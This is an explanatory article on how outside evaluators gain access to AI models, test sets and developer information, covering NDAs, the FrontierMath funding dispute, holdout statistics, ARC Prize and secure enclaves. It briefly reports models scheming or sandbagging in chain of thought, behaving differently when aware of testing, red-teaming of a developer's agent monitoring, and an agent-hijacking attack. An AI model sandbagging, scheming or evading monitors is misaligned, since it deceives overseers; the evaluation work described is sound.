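# How Independent Evaluators Get Access to AI Models, Benchmarks and Information

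## Who gives access to whom, and on what terms

Independent evaluators of artificial intelligence are people outside the companies that build AI models who test those models and check claims about them. Regulators, customers and the companies themselves use the results to judge what a model can do and whether it is safe to release. Evaluators usually have to get the model, the test questions and information about how the model was made from other organizations, which set conditions. An access arrangement is the set of terms, written or informal, on which a company or the creator of a test lets an evaluator use these things.

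A nonprofit laboratory might want to find out, before a new language model is released to the public, whether it could help someone break into computer networks. The company that trained the model keeps it on its own servers. The company also knows what text it used for training, which safeguards it added afterwards and what its own staff found in similar tests. The hacking exercises the laboratory would like to use may belong to someone else, such as a university group that keeps the solutions secret so that nobody can train a model on them. A foundation may be paying the laboratory's salaries. All of these parties have terms to settle before testing begins.

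### The parties

The developer is the company that trains and supplies the model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the largest. An independent evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its claims. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. The benchmark creator writes the benchmark and decides who may see it. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, created a benchmark that tests knowledge of virology. The funder pays for part of the work.

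One organization often fills several of these roles. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, writes and runs many of its own tasks. VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic, both developers, tested each other's models in 2025. OpenAI also paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, on which its own models were later tested.

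Readers therefore need to check case by case how independent an evaluation is, and METR makes this fairly easy. Under *Featured Research* on its homepage, it labels every risk assessment either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". In October 2026 the list had 22 entries, and only three were labelled "No company involvement". All three concerned the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. Every assessment of an American company's model or safety claims was labelled "Partnership".

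METR takes no payment for this work, but it accepts access and computing tokens from developers. It therefore depends on the developers it evaluates, because they can withdraw something it needs. A conflict of interest is an interest that could bias an evaluator's judgement. A testing firm that hopes a developer will renew its contract has a conflict of interest, even if its reports are scrupulous.

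### What changes hands

Benchmark creators usually supply the test material, which can end up in a model's training or tuning data. This is called contamination, and it raises the model's score without raising its ability. For example, a model trained on a web page with the answers to an exam will do well on that exam. To guard against contamination, a creator can keep a holdout set, a portion of the questions or answers that developers never receive. If a model scores far better on the published questions than on comparable ones from the holdout set, contamination is a likely cause.

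A model comes in many versions. A checkpoint is a version saved at one point in training, so an evaluator who receives a checkpoint a month before launch may not be testing the model the public gets. A helpful-only model is a version without trained refusals. If an ordinary model refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous virus, the evaluator can't tell whether it could have done so, but they can find out by testing the helpful-only version, which will answer.

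Access to any version of a model also varies in depth. With black-box access, the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs, as a customer does. With white-box access, the evaluator can see and change all of the internals, including the numerical weights that training produced. Grey-box access lies between the two and covers, for example, seeing the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. Access to the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, is separate. Developers often hide this text from ordinary users, but an evaluator may find a plan in it to give a wrong answer on purpose.

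Evaluators do much of their work on the setup around the model. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test, such as a program that lets it type commands on a practice computer. Elicitation is the work of getting the model to show its full ability, for example by rewriting the instructions after it failed only because it misread the required format. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and limited access can do the same. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists fewer false negatives (dangerous abilities that a test misses) among the main benefits of giving evaluators deeper access. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may also change how the model behaves. One sign of it is a remark in the chain of thought that a scenario looks staged.

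Evaluators can also receive information without access to a model. In May 2026, Anthropic gave METR the draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a check of one part of an Anthropic risk report. METR was studying the company's reasoning and could follow it only as far as the documents and answers allowed.

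Evaluators also need time, computing credits and staff help, and a shortage of any of these can undermine an arrangement even if its terms look generous. After early work with METR, Anthropic said the collaboration had required significant science and engineering support on its part. Someone familiar with the project later said this was because Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that served the model while the evaluators needed it to stay online, and because both organisations kept changing their contact people.

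### Routes to access

The simplest way to get access is through the public interface. Anyone can open an account, or download a model whose developer has released the weights, and start testing. Evaluators don't need permission, but they see the model only after release and usually with all its safeguards on. They are also bound by the developer's terms of use and may lose their account if they try to provoke dangerous answers. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue or ban people who test its system in good faith.

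Earlier or deeper access generally takes an invitation or a commission. The developer pays for a commission, while an invited evaluator uses its own money. The same programme can be a commission for one evaluator and an invitation for another. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors direct payment or credits for using its models, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that the difference matters less than it seems, because the developer controls the terms either way. An invited evaluator may still face limits on what it can report, and a paid one also has a conflict of interest. That seems right about the terms, although an evaluator with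 its own funds can at least afford to refuse them.

A government body can make its own agreement with a developer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. Under the US agreement, CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software on a user's behalf. This access was useful mainly as preparation, because the team used it to learn how the system fitted together and attacked the released version later. The team found two security flaws that it first thought were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to build an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let an intruder control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user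 on other websites.

The last route is a legal duty, which would not depend on the developer's goodwill. By late 2026, the European Union and Illinois had early examples. Political pledges are similar but not legally binding. For example, six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI agreed on 3 December 2026 to hire an external auditor by the end of that month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

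### What evaluators do with the access

OpenAI's account of November 2025 separates three forms of engagement, and they differ in how much the outsider decides.

In an independent evaluation, the outside team uses its own methods and reaches its own conclusion about a capability. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, several organisations tested how long the model could work unaided, whether it would deceive its overseers, and how well it could plan laboratory work or attack computer systems. OpenAI gave evaluators early checkpoints, some of its own test results and, where needed, a guarantee that it would keep no record of their queries. Teams working on cybersecurity and biology tested the model both with and without its safety measures. Others could read the model's chain of thought. OpenAI said, without giving a count, that this helped them identify cases of scheming or sandbagging (deliberately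 underperforming in a test) that they might have missed from the answers alone.

In a methodology review, the developer runs the experiments and outsiders review its methods. When OpenAI was preparing to publish the weights of its gpt-oss model, it wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the model for biological or cyber attacks. It estimated the worst case by retraining the model for those purposes itself. Outside reviewers, including METR, then spent several weeks examining the method and the records of the test runs, and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. It justified this kind of review by arguing, plausibly, that few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment to repeat such experiments. But all the data come from the developer's own runs. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments*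 (2025) acknowledges that such a review cannot catch errors that only appear when someone carries out the test.

The remaining form is probing by subject experts. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited specialists to test their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model. They scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. This adds practical knowledge that a fixed set of questions lacks, but the novice score is still an expert's guess.

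The Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts the same activities by purpose. Outside assessors may confirm the developer's work, test its claims by different methods, or supply expertise that it lacks. The access they need depends on the purpose. Confirmation relies largely on documents, while testing by different methods requires much more time with the model. An evaluator who has reports but no access to the model can therefore confirm the developer's work competently, but readers who mistake this for an independent test will give it too much weight.

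### The usual conditions

Nearly all non-public access begins with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that restricts what the evaluator may reveal. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, even the outputs of an unreleased model count as the company's confidential information. Redaction and attestation also affect what the evaluator's report can include. Redaction is the removal of material before publication, such as a paragraph that would expose how a safeguard works. An attestation is a developer's formal statement that something is true, given in place of the evidence. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an example of attestation in practice from November 2026. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deception by AI models, may publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo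 can establish it independently.

Such clauses reflect a disagreement about how much information developers should share by default. The Frontier Model Forum holds that developers should provide only the minimum an assessment needs, since every extra document can leak. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators get whatever they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share. The proposal concerns embedded evaluators, outsiders who work temporarily inside the developer with access to its internal systems, such as the METR employee who spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents. The two sides differ over who can judge what is relevant. An evaluator looking for a problem that nobody has noticed cannot say beforehand which records will show it, so a minimum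 fixed in advance will tend to leave those records out. Leaks are a real risk, but vetting evaluators and having them work on secure premises reduces it without limiting what they can investigate.

### How it began

The practice is recent. In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. They included ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that later became METR. The team tested several early versions of the model to see whether they might seek power or act autonomously. It could not fine-tune them (train them further for a particular task) and did not have access to the released version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

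METR later objected to people calling this work, and similar work on Anthropic's Claude, an audit. It described both as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR did all of the work under an NDA and had neither the right nor the duty to share its findings outside the companies. Nobody had formally committed to letting the findings affect a release.

In 2024 a critic who tracked AI companies' safety promises complained that they hardly used outside evaluators. METR seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023, and the critic at first found only one recent case of any evaluator testing a model before release. The complaint needed correcting because Google had given outside groups several weeks with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them switch off its safety filters. METR's own list shows no work with a developer between March 2023 and August 2024, which supports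 the critic's claim about METR. The critic also objected to counting red-teaming as evaluation, since it often meant individual experts trying to provoke bad behaviour for about ten hours each, whereas specialists had spent some 10,000 hours developing test suites.

Evaluators have gained more access since those complaints. By 2025, outside assessors of OpenAI's o3 had early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, according to the company's answer in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). By late November 2026, six METR employees had office space and internal access at Anthropic, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside organisations. NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public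 Radio, 2026) that many AI safety researchers thought OpenAI's terms fell far short of the "employee-like access" its chief executive had promised in September, a standard nobody had applied to GPT-4.

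## Benchmarks that a developer has paid for or seen

When a developer pays for a benchmark, it and the benchmark's creator have to agree on what the developer gets in return. The developer might get only its own score, or it might own the questions outright, so that the creator needs permission to show them to anyone else. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark created by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. Their arrangement was close to outright ownership by OpenAI, and the public learned of this only after OpenAI had used the benchmark to promote a new model.

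### Five rights over a benchmark

A contract for a benchmark can divide up five rights: owning the benchmark, seeing the questions, seeing the answers, running it on any model, and publishing the results. The owner decides who else may have the questions. Anyone who can see the questions can study what the test covers, and anyone who can also see the answers can mark a model's attempts as often as they like without asking the creator. The right to run the benchmark on any model lets the holder compare competitors. The right to publish matters most when the funder's model scores badly.

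In January 2025 Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out what rights Epoch and OpenAI had over the benchmark. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It could see every question, and every answer except those to 50 problems that Epoch planned to hold back. Epoch could run the problems on any company's models and publish the results, but it could not share the questions or answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written consent.

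Epoch therefore kept the rights it needed to report honestly on OpenAI's models. The terms were less fair to other developers. Epoch could test a Google model on FrontierMath, but Google, unlike OpenAI, could not study the problems or use them for its own experiments.

None of the five rights covers the freedom to say who paid for a benchmark. Epoch had also given up that freedom, which caused most of the trouble.

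### How the arrangement came to light

Epoch announced FrontierMath, a math benchmark, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, which typically take a specialist several hours each. The best models at the time solved no more than 2% of them. Epoch's paper did not mention OpenAI.

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI presented its o3 model and claimed a score of 25.2% on the benchmark, from a test it had run without Epoch. *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, in The Decoder, reported that Epoch posted a fifth version of its paper the same day, thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". Readers could not tell from the acknowledgement that OpenAI owned the problems or had most of the answers.

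Many of the mathematicians did not know either. They had signed NDAs to keep the problems secret, and Epoch had told them not to email problems or use online editors. According to an online post that started the controversy in January 2025, most of them believed that only Epoch would run the benchmark. Critics argued that some would have refused to work for OpenAI, or would have wanted more money than they accepted from a nonprofit.

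Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch first said the contract had specifically prevented Epoch from revealing either who the funder was or that OpenAI had access to much of the data. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch's later, fuller statement described a narrower restriction, under which it needed OpenAI's permission to publicly disclose the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement and got it shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract had never stopped Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, but Epoch had told only some of them.

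The second account also leaves a month-long delay that the contract does not clearly explain. Epoch was free to name OpenAI from 20 December, and it did, but it said nothing about ownership or access to the answers until January.

Epoch's description of the holdout set changed as well. Besiroglu wrote as if the set already existed and OpenAI had not seen it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said Epoch was still developing it. He personally believed OpenAI's score, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set. The fuller statement confirmed that the 50 problems were unfinished and added that OpenAI would own them and receive the questions, but not the solutions. So when OpenAI announced its score of 25.2%, nobody could check it by testing the model on problems whose solutions the company had never had.

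In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected to calling this a holdout. He wanted to see how the model did on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. His objection has merit, because a company with the questions can hire mathematicians to solve them. But that takes time and money, so withholding the answers still gives some protection.

### How seeing the questions helps without training on them

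Besiroglu said that OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Several critics told Epoch to get the promise in writing. One of the mathematicians replied that a written promise would not be very reassuring, since outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept it, and companies sometimes train on test data without noticing. A written promise would at least expose the company to more legal risk if a whistleblower revealed that it had broken it.

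Even a company that keeps such a promise can use the questions in other ways, such as to choose between checkpoints. Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints that would each solve 25% of such problems on average. On a test of 300 problems, chance alone moves each score up or down by about 2.5 percentage points. If those chance differences were independent, the best of the ten would score about 29%, and the developer could release that checkpoint and report that score. In practice the checkpoints would fail many of the same problems, so the gain would be smaller.

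The developer can also tune the prompts and the harness. If the model often runs out of time on these problems, engineers can rewrite the instructions until it finishes in time. An evaluator who tests a rival's model with a standard prompt doesn't give it this help.

A developer that has seen the questions can also use them to decide what training data to collect. If its model fails at algebraic geometry, the developer can buy more training problems in that subject without copying any test questions. The model may really improve at algebraic geometry, but the benchmark score will exaggerate its progress in mathematics as a whole if subjects outside the test got less attention.

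Some critics thought the main advantage was being able to run the test at any time. A developer with the answers can try dozens of small experimental models and keep whatever raises the score, while one that has to send each finished model to Epoch gets a single score for it, usually too late to change much.

OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese said that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". This claim goes well beyond the promise not to train on the data, and would rule out all of these uses for those two models. The timing makes it plausible, because work on the problems seems to have begun only around September 2024. But outsiders could not check the claim, and the timing argument does not apply to later models.

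### Epoch's own test of o3

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch published its results for the model on 18 April. o3 solved about 10% of the problems, well under half the share OpenAI had claimed in December.

Several things could explain the difference. Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25 percent independent test says try 10* (2025) notes that the released model was tuned for chat and use in products, so it was not quite the model OpenAI had tested. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had also said that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a great deal of computing power on each problem. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which matched Epoch's 10%.

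Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives two further possible explanations for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, and it may have tested the model on a different set of problems, since an earlier version of the benchmark had 180 problems and Epoch used 290. The smaller o3-mini showed a similar gap. OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch measured 11%, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*.

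These differences in set-up could account for the whole gap, so the retest is not evidence that OpenAI cheated. It also does not show whether there was contamination, because OpenAI had the answers to most of the 290 problems that Epoch used. Testing for contamination would require a comparison with results on the holdout set, using the same model and harness.

A score of 25% was also easy to misunderstand. FrontierMath's problems came in three tiers of difficulty, from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* points out that the best-known descriptions of the benchmark, such as "extremely challenging", were about the hardest quarter of the problems. Glazer said that o3 had solved problems in all three tiers but probably still struggled with the hardest.

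### What a holdout set can show

Suppose a model solves 40% of 250 problems that its developer has seen and 30% of 50 that Epoch has held out. The gap is 10 points, which looks suspicious. But the model might have done worse on the 50 by bad luck, and the standard error measures how much luck of this kind to expect. For the gap between two percentages it is:

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 250 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 50) ≈ 0.072

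The gap is only 1.4 times its standard error, which is about 7 points. Statisticians usually want a ratio of about two before they treat a gap as more than chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +24 points, so the model may have no unfair advantage on the problems its developer has seen, or it may have a large one.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the small holdout set, and moving problems into it helps, but not enough. Even if Epoch split the 300 problems into two sets of 150, the standard error of the difference in scores would be about 5.5 points, and a 10-point gap would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A benchmark of this size can reveal gross contamination but will usually miss a modest advantage.

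A nearly identical case came up in 2026. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, in the first three tiers, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the 53 held-out problems. Epoch said the difference was not statistically significant, which is consistent with the standard error of about 7.5 points from the formula above.

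The calculation also assumes that the two sets are equally hard. Harder held-out problems will make an uncontaminated model look contaminated, and easier ones can hide contamination.

The second possibility is a concern with Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems that Epoch added in 2025. Two are public, OpenAI can see 28 others with their solutions, and Epoch holds out the remaining 20. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI can see (18%) and 10 of the 20 held-out ones (50%). Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* takes this as "no evidence of over-fitting", meaning no sign that the model was fitted to the problems OpenAI had seen.

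That is correct but incomplete. If the two sets had been equally hard for the model, a difference this large in either direction would come up by chance only about 3% of the time, so the held-out problems were probably easier for it. GPT-5.4 Pro showed the same pattern, solving 25% of the exposed problems and 55% of the held-out ones, and so did GPT-5 Pro before it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved across two runs were held out. The easier holdout set could have hidden a small gain from OpenAI's access.

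Evaluators can check whether the two sets differ in difficulty by running a model from another developer that has seen neither. If that model also does 30 points better on the held-out problems, those problems are easier. If it does equally well on both sets, the difference in OpenAI's scores needs another explanation. Assigning problems to the sets at random also helps, but with only 20 problems in one set, the two can still differ in difficulty by chance.

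### The terms for later versions

For Tier 4, Epoch withheld the questions as well as the answers, which addresses much of Romer's objection. But this protection is limited, because an evaluator has to send the questions to a model to test it. Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so the held-out questions went to OpenAI's servers. It kept questions from DeepSeek by running DeepSeek-V3.2, which anyone can download, on another company's servers. That service produced so many errors that Epoch scored the model on a random sample of 100 problems from the first three tiers, which made the result less precise.

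In July 2026 Epoch launched FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, on different terms. Because the problems are unsolved, there are no answers to leak. Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks a proposed solution. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that Epoch alone owns the collection and sells access to the verifiers to anyone. On the collection's main page, *FrontierMath*, Epoch commits to offering that access uniformly and never exclusively. At the launch, OpenAI was the only buyer.

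The table compares the three arrangements. The terms for the four tiers are those Epoch described when it tested GPT-5.4, and the terms for Open Problems are those at launch.

| Right | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Open Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own the problems | OpenAI | OpenAI commissioned them | Epoch |
| See the questions | OpenAI: all 290 | OpenAI: 28 of 48 | Everyone |
| See the answers | OpenAI: 237 of 290 | OpenAI: 28 of 48 | No known answers; buyers get the verifiers |
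| Run the test on any model | Epoch | Epoch | Epoch; buyers can check their own models |
| Publish the results | Epoch | Epoch | Epoch |

Open access is fairer to other developers, but it does not stop a buyer from using the benchmark to improve its models. A company with a verifier can have a model make thousands of attempts and check which ones pass. This matters less here than in an ordinary test, because an attempt that passes will usually be a new mathematical result, however the model arrived at it. Epoch also retires each problem once a model has solved it.

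Epoch AI tried another approach in September 2026, with a public set of 68 unsolved problems. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, it accepts that solutions will end up in training data. It plans to correct for this afterwards by leaving out problems solved before a model's training data ended and comparing all models on the rest. The first models needed no correction because no solutions were known in August 2026, but the set of usable problems will shrink over time.

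In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the original benchmark's problems. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it had found errors in 42% of the problems, corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338. The restrictions on sharing may have made these errors harder to find, since few outsiders could read the problems. The errors are also another reason for caution about the earlier comparisons, because they would have distorted the gap between the exposed and held-out sets if the faulty problems were unevenly divided between them.

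Scores rose on the corrected version, although the ranking of models stayed much the same. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 led when that version launched, with 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on Tier 4. Its developer, Anthropic, had none of OpenAI's special access, so a model could get a top score without it.

OpenAI was still citing the benchmark in September 2026, when its *GPT-6 Astra* claimed a score of 98% on Tier 4. If this covers all 41 private problems in the corrected version, the model missed only one, so it must have solved nearly all of the problems Epoch had held out. In that case OpenAI's access to the other answers could explain very little of the score. In mid-November 2026 Epoch still stated on the benchmark's page that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had exclusive access to part of it.

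### Why creators take the money, and what Epoch now discloses

Problems written by experts are expensive. Epoch says paying mathematicians is the main cost of Open Problems, since both the problems and the verifiers take a lot of work. For the original FrontierMath, Epoch approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI, which also contributed technical expertise. One reader estimated that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million, based on Epoch's job advertisements, which reportedly offered $300 to $1,000 per problem. Epoch has not confirmed this estimate.

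Developers also have a good reason to want a clean test. A company that trains on its own benchmark can no longer use it to tell whether its next model is better, and may spend heavily on a method that does not work. McAleese made this point, calling hard, uncontaminated benchmarks incredibly valuable. The critic who had started the controversy replied that it was difficult to think of a valuable use that did not guide development in some way. They can both be right, because a developer that uses a benchmark to choose methods wants it to be accurate, but its scores then overstate the model's ability compared with those of a rival that has never seen the test. A high score also helps the developer's marketing, whether or not it is accurate.

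The cost alone does not explain why OpenAI needed exclusive access. A developer could pay for a benchmark and see none of it, or pay for part of it and let others see the same part. Epoch might have struggled to find a funder on those terms in 2024, but it has more choice now. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving gave it $22.7 million in general support in October 2026, more than ten times the highest estimate of what FrontierMath cost. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, paid for the Open Problems pilot.

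Epoch AI now promises to disclose all industry sponsorship and data access agreements, and to tell contributors about them before they start work. Its *Funders* page lists Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic among its past or present partners. OpenAI is listed three times, for the original benchmark, the 2026 audit of the benchmark's data and an Open Problems verifier. Before it accepts a partner, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish.

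Epoch's July 2025 test of xAI's Grok 4 shows how such a disclosure can work. Epoch stated that xAI had paid for the evaluation and supplied computing credits, that Epoch had signed no NDA, and that it published all results regardless of performance. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, so readers can see that the payment did not lead to a flattering result. Epoch also reported that connection errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems and that it generally counted these as wrong answers, which means the score may understate what the model could do.

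Epoch's list of funders gives the amounts of most donations, but not what companies pay for their projects, and it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Readers can therefore see that OpenAI pays Epoch, but not how much of Epoch's income comes from OpenAI.

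## Private test sets and public leaderboards

Epoch AI kept some FrontierMath questions from OpenAI, but it had to send them to OpenAI's servers to test OpenAI's models. Every creator of a secret test faces this problem, because the test can't run until the questions reach the model, and the developer doesn't want anyone else to have a copy of the model.

If the benchmark's creator sends the questions through the developer's interface, the developer can read them. The developer could give the evaluator the model's weights instead, but it has invested heavily in them and could not take them back after a leak. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) knew of no outside evaluator that had received a leading model's unprotected weights in order to keep a benchmark secret. Models with public weights, such as DeepSeek's, are the exception, because evaluators can run them on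 their own computers.

A developer can also contaminate a model by accident, for example by storing test questions among customer queries and later training on them. Xu and colleagues (2024), cited by Trask and colleagues, found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models they examined. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods do particularly little to protect the evaluator's secrets.

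### ARC Prize's three sets of tasks

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the first two versions, a model is given a few examples of coloured grids and must work out the rule that connects them and produce a new grid. The foundation divides the puzzles into public, semi-private and private sets.

Anyone can download the public puzzles and train on them. ARC Prize gets its official scores by sending the semi-private puzzles to commercial models through their developers' interfaces. It reserves the private puzzles for a contest in which entrants hand over their programs. In 2025, entrants could see their semi-private scores during the contest, but ARC Prize ran the private set only once, after entries had closed, so nobody could tune a program to it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the private set "theoretically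 free from leakage", but this protection depends on entrants handing over their code, which the large developers won't do with their models.

To protect its semi-private set, ARC Prize relies on companies' promises not to keep the questions. As of November 2026, its testing policy requires every company to sign a zero data retention agreement to that effect. ARC Prize also keeps web search off, since a model could leak a puzzle by typing it into a search engine. It accepts that some puzzles may leak anyway and releases a new version of the test about once a year.

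Outsiders can't check whether a company has deleted its copies, so a retention agreement has the same weakness as OpenAI's promise not to train on FrontierMath. New puzzles limit the damage from a leak, but they make it harder to follow progress over time. For example, the released version of OpenAI's o3, at the same setting, scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set and 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2's. To keep scores comparable over time, a creator has to write new questions that are as hard as the old ones.

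ARC Prize also looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private puzzles. Models usually score higher on the public set, so if that gap disappears, the semi-private set may have leaked too. The gap also shrinks as models approach a perfect score on both sets, so this check is least reliable for the oldest tests.

When ARC Prize verifies an open-source entry, it accepts the score only if the entry's results on two sets of tasks differ by no more than 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The limits differ because the gap in difficulty between the two sets varies by benchmark. The 3-point limit is strict, since a program that solves about half of the tasks could easily get scores more than 3 points apart on two equally hard sets of 120.

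In June 2026, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 rather than let Anthropic store the questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reported that Anthropic would keep all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days but would not train on it. Anthropic adopted the policy to defend against misuse and cyberattacks. In September, Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reported that, after customers complained, Anthropic launched a new system that it said gave them the same privacy as zero retention.

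Developers get little control in return for cooperating. ARC Prize accepts donations and computing credits from them, but says donors get no access to the semi-private or private puzzles and cannot delay a result. It publishes scores for an unreleased model within 30 days of its release. It also tells developers not to expect repeated tests to help them improve a model, and it can bar those that break the rules. Small companies have less access, since a commercial interface must bring in more than $10 million a month to qualify for the verified leaderboard. ARC Prize argues that companies with many paying customers are under more pressure to build models that work well outside the test.

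### What the o3 preview had practised on

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested an early version of o3 at OpenAI's invitation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private puzzles, within the usual spending limit. With 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%, and ARC Prize later estimated the cost of that run at about $456,000. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had scored 5%.

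OpenAI disclosed that it had trained this version on 75% of the public training set, but gave no further details. ARC Prize publishes that set for people to use, and its puzzles were not in the semi-private test, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. But it had been trained on the same kind of puzzle, and ARC Prize could not say how much this had raised the score because it had not tested a version without that training.

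Comparing the public and semi-private scores doesn't settle this. At the lower computing level, the model scored 82.8% on 400 public evaluation puzzles, about 7 points higher than on the semi-private set. That gap is only 1.5 times its standard error, and ARC Prize considers the public puzzles easier. Practice on similar puzzles would raise both scores.

OpenAI said it had not trained the o3 model released in April 2025 directly on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that this model scored 41% and 53% at the two settings that returned enough answers to count. The released model also differed from the preview in tuning and computing power, as in the FrontierMath retest, so the drop cannot be put down entirely to the lack of direct training. The same article says that the preview's training had included 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which could be taken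 to include test puzzles. The December wording is more specific and probably more accurate.

### Running the test where neither side can look

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. An evaluator and a developer could each send their secrets to an enclave, which would run the test and release only the results.

The protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into the chip, which uses them to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory. It also computes and signs a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the software loaded into the enclave. The evaluator and the developer compare this fingerprint with that of the software they agreed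 on. If the two match, the evaluator sends the questions and the developer sends the weights, both over encrypted connections. The enclave shuts down after the test.

The fingerprint only helps people who know what the software does. A developer's code for running its model may be a trade secret too, and hidden code could copy the questions and send them out. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code if a program confirms that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that it won't collude with the cloud company that owns the machine.

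OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried the procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). In place of a secret model and secret test data, it used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and five rows of a biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the parties took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to agree on the test and run it, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

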